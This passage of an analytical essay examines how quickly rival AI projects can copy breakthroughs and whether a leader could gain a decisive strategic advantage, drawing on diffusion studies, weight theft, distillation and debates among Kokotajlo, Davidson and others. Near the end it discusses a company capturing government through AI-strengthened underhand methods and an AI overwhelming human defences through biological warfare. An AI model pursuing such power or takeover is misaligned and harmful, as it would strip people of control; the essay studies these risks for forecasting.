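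A second project may also make the jump in time but still be too weak to compete, because in a week-long takeoff even a few days' delay leaves a large capability gap. The date of its jump is therefore only the earliest date it could become a serious competitor.

Finally, a shared cause may reach only some of the projects. If a new chip helps only developers that can buy hundreds of thousands of units, two or three projects may jump together and leave everyone else behind. No single project would be ahead, but power could still be concentrated among very few developers.

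## How fast rivals copy a breakthrough

A project that misses a jump can still catch up by copying one that made it. The copying time runs from the first project's breakthrough until the rival matches it, by whatever route. In that time the rival has to notice the breakthrough, learn enough about it to build its own version, and then build it. Which step takes longest varies widely.

Rivals may also get hold of different parts of a breakthrough. A rival that gets the idea knows what to try. One that gets the trained model has the capability straight away, though it may not know how to train a better one. Practical skill, such as a sense of why a training run is failing and how to rescue it, lets a team turn an idea into a working system.

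### Publications and people

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed firms in 130 American industries about how they learned of rivals' new technology. Respondents rated each method from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.1 | 4.8 |
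| Publications and technical meetings | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Hiring the rival's researchers | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Reading patents | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Talking to the rival's employees | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Independent research was rated highly as a way to learn from a rival. One person who tested the questionnaire said that working out what a competitor had done could also help a firm's other research. The rating suggests that a firm without good researchers of its own will be slow to copy. Licensing was rated almost as highly, but it depends on the leader's consent.

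A published idea can reach every rival on the same day, though they may take much longer to use it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the delay by the most common gap between a scientific paper and later citations to it. By this measure, science spread between firms in 3.3 years, and technology spread between the same firms in 4.8 years. Both figures probably overstate the delay for an obvious breakthrough, because they cover ordinary research and because a citation appears only after someone has finished and published the later work.

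A project can stop rivals from learning this way by not publishing. Even a patent may reveal too much. The economist Edwin Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes two unpatented products that rivals could have imitated more cheaply and quickly if the innovator had patented them, because the patent would have disclosed essential information that the innovator was keeping secret.

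People hold much of the knowledge that publications leave out. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) writes that engineers usually can't find the specialised know-how they need in print. They have to develop it themselves, which can be slow and expensive, or ask other specialists. The people most likely to have it are often engineers at competing firms. In the survey by Levin and colleagues, respondents in one group of 43 industries gave hiring a rival's researchers the highest average rating of any way to learn about new processes.

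A rival that hires one of the leader's researchers can learn an idea from them on the first day. Skill takes longer to move if it is spread across a team, since the rival may need to hire several members and give them time to rebuild what they had. The leader can limit what rivals learn this way by telling each employee only what their own task requires, but then its researchers will also learn less from one another.

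### What a released product gives away

Firms found it easier to learn about a new product than a new process by taking the product apart. A customer can open up a machine but can't see the factory process that made it. Training an AI model is similarly hidden from users, who can see what a released model does, how fast it runs and what it costs, but not the training data or the failed experiments. If the developer releases the model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model, but they still don't learn everything about how to train the next one.

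Complexity can make a product hard to copy even when patents offer little protection. Levin and colleagues found several industries, including guided missiles, in which patents were fairly ineffective but duplication was still very expensive. They attributed this to the difficulty of working out how such complex products function.

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, lets a rival get some of a model's capability without learning how the developer built it. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, describes an early example. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of a larger model called BERT with 40 percent fewer parameters. Training it took about 3 percent of the computing power used to train BERT.

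The saving from distillation depends on somebody having already paid to train the larger model, so distillation helps a follower much more than it helps a leader. According to the essay, it makes existing capabilities cheaper but doesn't by itself give access to higher ones. A rival can come close to the leader through distillation alone, but it needs its own research to get ahead.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months while using less computing power for training. Epoch AI finds this less mysterious if training methods improve severalfold each year, especially if DeepSeek also used a lot of distillation. But Epoch AI also notes an argument that distillation doesn't explain all of the catching up by Chinese developers. The case shows that a rival can match an important advance within months, but not how much of DeepSeek's progress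 came from distillation and how much from its own work.

Rivals need a model's outputs to distil it, so a developer can slow them by delaying release, showing users less of the model's intermediate reasoning, or limiting how much output any one customer can collect. Each measure makes the product less useful or less profitable. Suppose a project uses a new model internally for six months before selling access, and rivals then need three months to match it. The copying time is nine months, but an outsider counting from the release date would put it at three.

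### Theft of methods and weights

A rival that steals the weights of the leader's model gains its capability almost at once if it has the hardware and software to run the model, however many years the leader spent on the research. Stolen code, training data and records of experiments take longer to use, but the rival can learn from them how to make later models.

If the leader keeps improving, it matters whether a rival steals the model's weights or the leader's methods. Suppose the leader's model doubles in capability every three months, and a rival steals a copy that it can run but not improve. The rival will be level with the leader on the day of the theft and behind by a factor of four six months later. Stealing the methods may help the rival keep up after that first day.

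This distinction would weaken if AI systems automated AI research. A stolen model could then do the research needed to build its successor, though the thief would still need computers. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could run roughly a tenth as many copies of the model, and would have less computing power left over for experiments and training.

Secrecy works differently for model weights than for ideas, because the leader can restrict access to a file but can't make an employee forget an idea. It can limit the number of people and machines that handle the weights and watch for attempts to move them. But a rival needs only one successful theft, and the leader can't take back a stolen copy. If the leader doesn't notice the theft, it may also think it still has a lead that it has lost.

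### Knowing that something is possible

A successful demonstration can help rivals even if it doesn't reveal the method. Once they know the goal is within reach, they can more easily justify spending money on it and continuing after a failure. What the demonstration shows may also help them rule out some approaches.

In the earlier example of five projects, each with a rate of 0.5 successes a year, the expected wait for a second success was six months. If the news leads the other four to put enough people on the problem to quadruple their rates, the wait falls to about six and a half weeks, even though the projects have shared no technical information.

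The leader can keep this knowledge from rivals only by hiding the result as well as the method. That is hard for a company that wants to sell the result. It may be easier for a project that uses a new system mainly for its own research, because outsiders might see only that its later products improve faster.

### How soon industrial rivals find out and catch up

Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) used data from 100 American firms. It found that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about a new product or process and how it worked within about a year. If a project took two years or more to develop, competitors therefore often knew about it before it was finished.

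Learning about a product is only part of copying it. In an earlier study, Mansfield and his colleagues looked at 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and for the other 14 the innovating firm estimated the cost and time an imitation would require. On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. Imitation time was measured from the start of the imitator's research to the date its product went on sale.

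Imitation times and costs varied widely around the averages. For about half of the products, imitation took either less than 40 percent or more than 100 percent of the original time. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to develop.

How far a rival finishes behind the leader depends heavily on when it starts copying. Suppose an innovation takes two years to develop and imitating it takes 70 percent as long, or about 17 months. If the rival starts a year after the product appears, when the details have leaked, it finishes about 29 months behind. If it starts as soon as it hears of the decision to develop the product, 12 to 18 months into the project, it finishes only 5 to 11 months behind. A rival can save more time by learning early what the leader is attempting than by imitating faster.

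Levin and colleagues asked firms how long it would take to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market, and the answers fit the longer of these two estimates. For a major unpatented product, the median answer was under a year in 25 of 129 industries and one to three years in 89. In the other 15, it was more than three years or respondents thought timely duplication impossible. For a typical unpatented product, the median answer was under a year in 85 industries, so bigger advances took longer to copy even without a patent.

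The most common estimate was that three to five firms could copy a major innovation, compared with six to ten for a typical one. Mansfield found that imitators had matched 60 percent of patented, successful innovations within four years of their introduction. But it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in coal, steel, railroads and brewing to start using a set of important new techniques. A second competitor may therefore appear long before a technology is widespread. The shorter time is more relevant here because one strong rival may be enough to stop a leader from dominating.

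These surveys are old, and they measure the time needed to get a product to market, which often meant building a plant. A rival can copy software without a plant, so some AI advances should spread faster. Others need a large data centre, and a rival without one may take at least as long as an industrial firm.

### From the first holder to the second

AI Impacts found ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than a century of progress in some measure, and 53 that produced smaller or less certain jumps. It was studying the size of jumps, so it did not record how soon others caught up. Individual cases show that others can take years or only weeks to match a very large jump.

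The atomic bomb spread slowly. According to Bostrom's list, the Soviet Union took four years to match the United States, even though its spies had obtained secrets from the American project and it had been public knowledge since August 1945 that such a bomb worked.

The bomb's costs help to explain the delay. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the American programme cost 20 to 26 billion dollars in 2014 prices. About 90 percent of this went on building factories and producing fissile material. Once the factories existed, another bomb cost roughly 335 million dollars, or less than 2 percent of the total. A spy could give the Soviet Union a design, but it still had to build its own plants to make the uranium or plutonium.

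The high-temperature superconductor of 1987 spread much faster. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a threshold temperature. As Grace explains, physicists thought the leading theory ruled out thresholds above about 30 kelvin, or roughly −243 °C. In 1986, researchers at IBM found a ceramic with a threshold of about 30 kelvin. At the end of January 1987, another team found that a related compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen worked at 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts this jump as 140 years of progress.

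One of the discoverers, Paul Chu, wanted to protect his patent and refused to disclose the compound's exact composition until a journal published it on 2 March. According to Time, other scientists thought they could easily guess it and went to work. Researchers at one IBM laboratory duplicated the compound and worked out its crystal structure, and colleagues at another then made thin films of it overnight. A group at Berkeley also reproduced the record. One researcher recalled in Physics Today that he had expected the material to be hard to reproduce because his X-ray measurements showed a confusing mixture of substances, but he and others managed it within 48 hours.

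The compound needed no special factory, and its discoverers had worked in a modest laboratory at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. According to the American Physical Society's *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System*, their equipment was relatively ill-suited even to measuring the new threshold. IBM and Bell Labs, two of their rivals, had better equipment and experience with similar materials. Neither company had made the 93-kelvin discovery, but the two were soon almost tied in the race for patent rights.

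Even here, the first stage of copying had been slow. IBM's researchers published the 1986 ceramic in late summer, under a cautious title. Only one of the 3,080 abstracts contributed to the APS meeting the following March was about the new ceramic, and it came from IBM itself, Physics Today reported. Interest grew by mid-December, after a group in Tokyo had confirmed the result. According to APS, Chu's group also confirmed it that month and then looked for better materials. By the time of the 93-kelvin discovery, many laboratories were paying attention and had the right ingredients, so they needed only days to copy it.

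The size of a jump is therefore little help in predicting how long rivals will take to copy it. The bomb was a much larger jump than the superconductor, but the difference in copying time is easier to explain by what rivals had to build. Two cases are too few to establish a general relationship.

A long wait for a second example doesn't always mean that copying is difficult. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858, and the next success came eight years later. The same businessman, Cyrus West Field, led both efforts, so he didn't need to discover anyone's secret. Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support, and part of the rest to a cable that broke at sea. Anyone could see the *Great Eastern*, but decades passed before anyone built a larger ship. Its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years, so rivals had little reason to want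 one. Lack of interest is much less likely to delay the copying of an AI system with obvious commercial or military value.

### What does not leak

A rival can learn the idea behind a breakthrough and still lack the leader's know-how. When an imitation cost as much as the original in Mansfield's sample, the reason was often that the innovator had better know-how from developing and making related products. Patents don't disclose this know-how, and rivals can't easily get it, at least for a time. They may have to repeat many of the innovator's mistakes.

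A leader may also benefit from its lead after rivals have copied the product. Levin and colleagues found almost no relationship between how long imitation took in an industry and how much its firms gained from being first or from learning through production. A firm could gain from being first even where duplication was quick and cheap. Similarly, an AI project might use a few months' lead to win customers or improve its next model, and so keep an advantage once the breakthrough is no longer secret.

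The computers that train AI models are a rough counterpart to the atomic bomb's factories. Epoch AI describes training methods whose benefit grows with the amount of computing power. One example is the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares it with an older design called the LSTM. In a small training run of 10^15 operations, the Transformer matched the performance of an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as much computing power. In a run 30 times larger, it matched an LSTM trained with 26 times as much.

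Suppose a leader uses the larger amount of computing power and a rival uses the smaller, so the leader has 30 times as much. If the rival copies the Transformer completely on the same day the leader adopts it, the switch has the same effect as multiplying the leader's computing power by 26 and the rival's by only 6.3. Measured by the computing power the old design would need to match these results, the leader's advantage grows from 30-fold to about 124-fold.

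At 10^23 operations, much closer to the scale of recent large models, a simple extrapolation puts the total gain at more than 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. But the researchers ran their experiments at no more than 10^18 operations, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls it heroic and warns that the effect might change with scale.

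Large computers also help a project find out which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Even if the leader publishes a hundred promising methods, a rival with small computers may be unable to tell which few are worth adopting if the leader keeps the results of its large tests secret. Other methods can be useful only at large scale. Epoch AI thinks that training a model to reason step by step would plausibly have been a waste of time at the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, but probably becomes very important at the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

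None of this protects a leader from a rival with similar computing power. A method that works only at very large scale might spread within weeks among the few projects that can use it and leave everyone else further behind.

### How quickly the cost of catching up falls

A rival with fewer computers may be able to match the leader's result later, because better methods and data reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI collected several estimates of this rate. In December 2025, Scher, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 20 each year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200. That same month, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI gave a main estimate of 6, with a range from 2 to 50 across families of models. Another of their methods gave a central estimate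 of 10, with individual results from 2 to 400.

A short calculation turns these rates into copying times. If a rival has 1/*k* of the computing power that the leader used, and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, the rival can match the leader's result after

ln *k* / ln *g* years

The table assumes that the rival learns of every improvement at once and that its own computing power stays the same.

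| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Rival has a tenth of the leader's | Rival has a hundredth of the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2.6 years |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 18 months |
| 200-fold | 5 months | 10 months |

A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would therefore plausibly take from about five months to more than three years to copy the breakthrough. If the rival also triples its computing power every year, a 15-month wait shrinks to just under 10 months. Either way, the rival will have reached only the level the leader had at the start, and the leader may have advanced since then.

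The estimates vary so much partly because the data are thin. Researchers often don't know how much computing power a developer used, and one unusual pair of models can distort the result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computation. If the computation needed for the same performance fell fivefold every month, it would fall more than 240 million-fold in a year, which is not a credible measure of progress. The essay's best guess is that it falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50.

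The causes of the fall also affect who can benefit from it. Epoch AI thinks much of it comes from better training data, including data that other models generate. A rival can benefit if it can buy similar data or use a strong model to make its own, but not if the leader keeps both the data and the model to itself. Some of the rest may come from methods that work better at larger scale. If so, part of the measured fall happened because developers were building bigger computers, and a rival whose computers stay small would catch up more slowly than the table implies.

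Using some of these estimates as evidence of fast copying is also circular. Epoch AI concedes that the statistical model in one earlier paper treated every laboratory as having equally good methods and data at any given time, which could be true only if laboratories copied each other instantly. This assumption is clearly false, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that it could make the estimated rate of progress much too high or too low. The lag between the best closed models and the open-weight models that match them is a more direct measure of copying, though it can't show whether leaks would speed up along with research if AI systems took over the work.

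## How a lead can grow while progress is smooth

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a project's lead could grow while progress is smooth, so a project may get far ahead without any jump. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

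### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo starts from military history and measures military strength with the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player with 400 more points than an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have had a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. His examples include Germany in 1939 against the world of about 1910, and the iron-hulled steamships that made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No state was ever 30 years ahead of all its rivals, so the great powers kept one another in check.

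He then scales the 30 years down. If technology advances ten times as fast, the same progress takes three years, and at a hundred times as fast it takes 0.3 years (less than four months). A lead of between 0.3 and 3 years might therefore be decisive, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology today.

The leader also has to keep its lead. Kokotajlo uses a simple model to argue that it can do this without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, contrary to a common objection. In the model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Every project can use its own secrets and everything others publish. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 90 ideas a month, the leader keeps ten secret, and its nearest rival keeps nine secret. The leader makes less than a tenth of all the discoveries, but it gains one idea a month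 on its rival.

This works only while the leader can use outsiders' research. Forethought models a country that has 25 percent of world output and has to grow without the other countries. If growth speeds up with size and the others trade among themselves, their combined economy will outgrow that country's. Kokotajlo thought it would be hard for rival AI projects to form such a bloc, because AI research depends heavily on a few gifted people talking face to face. If they did form one, he would count it as another project that might win a decisive advantage.

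The argument also assumes that the leader can keep its secrets and do without the money it would earn by selling them. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to become only slightly more common, even if research became 10 to 100 times faster. He pointed out that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was then losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year, so an AI project could survive for years without a profit.

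In the scenario he sketched, the leading companies "go quiet", and spying, sales and leaks cut a one-year lead to six months. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach the 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

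### A lead in ideas and a lead in months

In January 2021 Kokotajlo published a correction, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in clock time. A project that has hoarded thirty ideas is three months ahead if the follower gains ten ideas a month, but only nine days ahead if the follower gains a hundred a month, even though none of the thirty has leaked.

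How faster progress affects the clock-time lead depends on what causes the speedup. If projects share nothing and each one's speed depends only on the ideas it has, they all follow the same path and the clock-time lead stays fixed. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second stays three seconds behind.

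He thought it more realistic that the leader would get most of its new ideas from published work. In his example, it gets 90 percent of them that way and discovers the other 10 percent itself. Most of the acceleration then helps the leader and its rivals equally. The table applies both cases to the leader with thirty hoarded ideas.

| Situation | Follower's new ideas per month | Lead in ideas | Lead in clock time |
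|---|---|---|---|
| Before progress speeds up | 10 | 30 | 3 months |
| After a tenfold speed-up, if every project hoards everything | 100 | 300 | 3 months |
| A year after a tenfold speed-up, if 90 ideas a month are public | 99 | 42 | 13 days |

In the last row, the leader adds ten secret ideas a month and the follower adds nine. The leader's advantage in ideas has grown by 40 percent, but its clock-time lead has shrunk by more than 80 percent.

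Leads therefore shorten automatically when public research speeds up. According to Kokotajlo, if the leader produces only a small share of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

One reader thought the mistake left the central claim intact. Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive advantage was still possible without a jump, but he thought the corrected argument nearly supported the opposite conclusion. The more widely research is distributed during takeoff, the more strongly this effect works against any one project.

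### Why a lower threshold doesn't rescue the argument

The mistake matters even though the lead needed for dominance is also supposed to shrink as progress speeds up. The leader's actual lead, measured in time, shrinks by the same proportion, so the leader gets no closer to the threshold. At ten ideas a month, a required lead of 30 years is 3,600 ideas. At a hundred ideas a month, the required lead falls to three years, which is still 3,600 ideas. A leader with thirty hoarded ideas has 1/120 of what it needs in either case.

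In the original argument, Kokotajlo assumed that a lead of up to three years in today's world would be just as long in a world where three years would be decisive. At ten ideas a month, a three-year lead is 360 ideas. Once the pace has risen to a hundred a month, those 360 ideas are a lead of only 3.6 months. To be three years ahead at the new pace, the leader must have ten times as many ideas that its rivals lack.

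Another reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo thought it might, and that this could make a better model. The change would not help the leader in this example, who would need to be 3,600 ideas ahead throughout and would still be only thirty ahead.

### How long must a decisive lead be?

The required lead may shrink in proportion to the speed of progress, but this is still a conjecture. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series Situational Awareness (2024) supports it with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The coalition still destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. He suggests that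 a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a rapid takeoff.

The Gulf War is good evidence that a lead of 20 to 30 years can decide a war between modern armies. It is much weaker evidence that a lead of a few months would do so if progress were faster. A state 30 years ahead would have had decades to use its advantage, whereas a project 0.3 years ahead would have less than four months. If fighting a war or taking control of a country doesn't speed up along with research, the required lead can't shrink indefinitely.

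Nuclear weapons may also keep a technological lead from turning into dominance. In the discussion of Forethought's essay, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The United States can dominate neither country, because both can threaten nuclear retaliation. To dominate such an opponent, even a leader who is many years ahead in other respects needs to be able to destroy or block the opponent's nuclear forces.

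Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, conceded that he had overlooked this but expected a country with a large enough technological lead to eventually gain that ability. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could provide it within a couple of years, for example by locating submarines and improving missile defence. Neither argument shows that the necessary lead would be exactly one tenth as long if research were ten times as fast.

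The 30-year figure is also based on great powers, which already had armies, industry and territory. Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major world power might get far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he did not think the same of a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government, because it might take control of the government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, all strengthened by AI. That advantage would be different in kind from the military one in his historical examples, so a 30-year lead in weapons is a poor guide to how large it would have to be.

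### When the leader grows faster

Kokotajlo's correction does not apply to a leader that keeps progressing faster than the follower. Suppose both projects' capabilities grow at steady exponential rates, without jumps, and the leader's rate is 20 percent higher. In a year, the leader makes as much progress as the follower would make in 14.4 months. A leader that starts three months ahead is therefore 5.4 months ahead after one year and 15 months ahead after five. If the follower's capability doubles every year, the leader's capability goes from 1.19 times the follower's to 1.37 times in the first year.

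If the growth rates stay constant, the general formula is

*L*(*t*) = *L*₀ + *gt*

Here *L*₀ is the initial lead, *t* is the time that has passed, and *g* is the leader's advantage in growth rate as a fraction of the follower's rate. In the example, *L*₀ is three months and *g* is 0.2. If both grow at the same rate, *g* is zero and the lead never changes. If the leader grows 20 percent slower than the follower, *g* is −0.2 and the follower catches up after 15 months.

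A small difference in growth rates can add up to a very large gap. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) reports that income per person was roughly five times as high in Britain as in Mali in 1800, and is now about 25 times as high. An average difference in growth of about 0.7 percentage points a year is enough to widen the gap that much, but it took more than two centuries. A small difference therefore matters in AI only if progress is very fast or the leader can keep its advantage for a long time.

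A faster-growing leader can also rebuild a lead that a general speed-up has shortened. In the earlier example, the rise from ten to a hundred ideas a month cut the leader's three-month lead to nine days. If the leader now gains 120 ideas a month and the follower 100, the leader will be 270 ideas ahead after a year, a lead of 2.7 months. At that rate, the lead would take almost 15 years to reach 3,600 ideas. If the follower instead gained a thousand ideas a month and the leader 20 percent more, the lead would grow by 200 ideas a month and reach 3,600 in about 18 months.

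The leader's advantage in growth depends partly on its share of all research. Suppose the field produces 100 ideas a month. The leader produces 30 and keeps them secret, its nearest rival does the same with ten, and everyone else publishes the remaining 60. The leader then gains 90 ideas a month and the rival 70, so the lead grows by about 3.4 months a year. If the leader instead produces only 12, the rival still produces ten, and everyone else publishes 78, the leader gains 90 and the rival 88, so the lead grows by only about eight days a year.

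This fits the view Kokotajlo came to after finding his mistake. He wrote that if a single company was doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, this would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation for the figure. The example suggests that the nearest rival's share matters as much as the leader's. If two companies each do 30 percent of the research and hoard it, neither gains on the other.

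### Will leaks speed up along with research?

In the last example, no secret ever leaks. In practice, the number of secrets a leader holds depends on how long they last. Suppose that a tenth of the ideas in a field are the leader's secrets, that each leaks after a year, and that the rival has no secrets of its own. If the field produces ten ideas a month, the leader holds 12 secrets at any time, and the rival would need 1.2 months to gain that many ideas. If the field produces a hundred ideas a month, the leader holds 120 secrets, but the rival would still need 1.2 months to gain that many.

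So if leaks stay at their old pace, a leader that keeps producing the same share of ideas can keep its clock-time lead, even as the threshold for dominance falls. If leaks also speed up tenfold, the leader still holds only 12 secrets, which at the new pace give it a lead of less than four days. What remains of Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends heavily on his 2019 premise about leaks.

His reason for the premise was that people would still work in companies and governments and use much the same internet, though he was not particularly confident about it. A reader who replied to the correction similarly argued that spying and leaking depend on social arrangements, which would change more slowly than AI technology. Kokotajlo agreed, but did not know whether this would offset the automatic shortening of leads. He would predict only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely than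 in earlier periods of accelerating growth.

Historically, the pace at which human institutions copy innovations has not been fixed. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) covers 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average time between a product's commercial launch and the entry of later competitors fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986. Entry became almost ten times as fast while humans were still doing the copying.

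These figures don't show that copying speeds up exactly as much as innovation, because they don't measure how much faster innovation became. The interval also ends when competitors enter the market, even if their products are much worse than the leader's.

Other evidence suggests that catching up fully may take much longer than getting a first copy. Coefficient Giving cites a study by Comin and Mestieri of 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. New technologies have been reaching poor countries sooner, and the internet arrived about six years after it reached rich ones. But the gap in how intensively countries use these technologies has been widening. The smartphone took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. A rival AI project might likewise learn a method quickly but take years to build enough data centres to use it as widely as the leader does.

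Kokotajlo defended his premise again in 2025, in the discussion of Forethought's essay. He wrote that if China were making progress at 100 times the normal speed, American engineers would still take about as long as before to examine a new Chinese product and work out how to make it. Davidson objected that a copier starts with clues, such as the product itself or a public demonstration. If AI makes designing something from scratch 100 times faster, it should also speed up copying.

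Davidson had assumed that both countries would have advanced AI, while Kokotajlo had pictured a leader with superintelligence and a follower with human engineers. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might become almost 100 times faster if both sides had similar AI.

A rough calculation shows how much the follower's tools matter. Suppose human engineers would take ten years to develop a product, and copying it would take 70 percent as long, which is the average Mansfield found.

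| Who does the work | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Leader develops it, with AI that makes the work 100 times faster | 5 weeks |
| Follower copies it, with equally good AI | 4 weeks |
| Follower copies it, with AI that makes the work 10 times faster | 8 months |
| Follower copies it, without AI | 7 years |

Whether leaks keep up with research therefore depends on how good the follower's AI is, and so partly on how far ahead the leader already is. Kokotajlo drew on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that he helped to write. In that scenario, when the leader's AI is speeding up its research 100-fold, a project six months behind still has AI worse than the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead in such a takeoff might be worth a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He agreed that the follower might then copy too slowly to catch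 up. With a lead of a few days, the two projects' tools would be much more alike.

Davidson gave two reasons why the follower might still recover. First, when software progress levels off, the follower will reach about the same level of AI as the leader, and it may have years to catch up if factories and robots take that long to build. Second, it might be able to rent the leader's systems and use them for copying. If several companies in the leading country compete for foreign customers, they may find it hard to refuse the follower. A single company that developed all the new products itself would have much more reason to forbid this.

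Davidson also thought that selling and publishing had probably done more to help others copy OpenAI's o1 than spies or hackers had. Even if the leader could stop every leak, it would still have to give up some sales and publicity to keep its methods secret.

### Smooth growth that acts like a jump

If growth is steep enough, a leader of a few months can look to outsiders as though it had jumped. Sammy Martin's *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020) shows this by changing one part of Bostrom's growth model. In the original, an AI system suddenly becomes able to improve itself when it reaches a certain level of intelligence. Martin lets this ability increase gradually. The model can be written as

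d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *s* · *q*(*I*) · *I*) · *I*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *c* is the constant effort of the outside world, and *q*(*I*) is the fraction of its intelligence that the system can usefully apply to improving itself. This fraction rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. The parameter *d* sets how abruptly it rises, and *s* sets how powerful self-improvement is. If *d* is infinite, the ability to self-improve appears all at once, as in Bostrom's model.

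When Martin made progress in the model more continuous, growth rose above its old trend earlier and the transition was smoother. In one comparison, the system reached the level he identified with AGI at time 1.5 in a continuous scenario and after time 2 in the discontinuous one. These time units have no fixed length in years.

In another run, Martin set *s* to 5, which makes self-improvement very powerful. Without self-improvement, intelligence doubled every 0.7 units of time. The continuous scenarios had two doublings of intermediate length, then a third that took less than 0.05 units. In the discontinuous scenario, the doubling time stayed at 0.7 units until the same sudden drop. Martin converted these results into economic growth using what he called an "irresponsible assumption". If the economy now doubles every 23 years, one of the continuous scenarios has doublings of nine years, four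 years and about one year. The discontinuous scenario has two doublings of 23 years and then one of about a year.

The continuous path gives more warning, but it ends in growth that is just as steep. If capability had been doubling once a year, a fall in the doubling time from 0.7 to 0.05 units would make it double in less than four weeks. If that pace lasted three months, a leader with a three-month lead would become at least 11 times as capable as its follower, compared with 1.19 times before.

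Martin uses "practical discontinuity" to describe a case where one project seems, to the outside world, to surge ahead without warning. Either a true discontinuity in the ability to self-improve or steep continuous growth would be enough to cause this. When he reduced *s* to 0.1, takeoff was much slower, even if the ability to self-improve appeared fairly abruptly. In this model, the capability gap depends more on how powerful self-improvement is than on how suddenly it begins.

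The model leaves out copying and physical limits, and it treats intelligence as a single number. It also lets growth reach infinity in a finite time, which requires doubling times to shrink toward zero. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time for each round of the loop, from better AI to better AI research and back, must quickly approach zero. If each round requires a training run of several weeks, growth may still be faster than exponential, but it will not reach infinity in a finite time. The gap between a leader and a follower a few months behind would then be smaller than the model predicts.

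Even a small lead might be enough for a decisive advantage if it is in the right ability. Sotala argued in 2016 that a hard takeoff would be sufficient for such an advantage but not necessary. He suggested asking which skills an AI needs and how good it has to be at each compared with humans. If attack is easier than defence in some field, such as biological warfare, a relatively small edge there could overwhelm human defences, even if the AI were only moderately good at logistics and production. Its abilities might improve smoothly the whole time, and it would gain the decisive advantage when its ability to attack passed others' ability to defend themselves.

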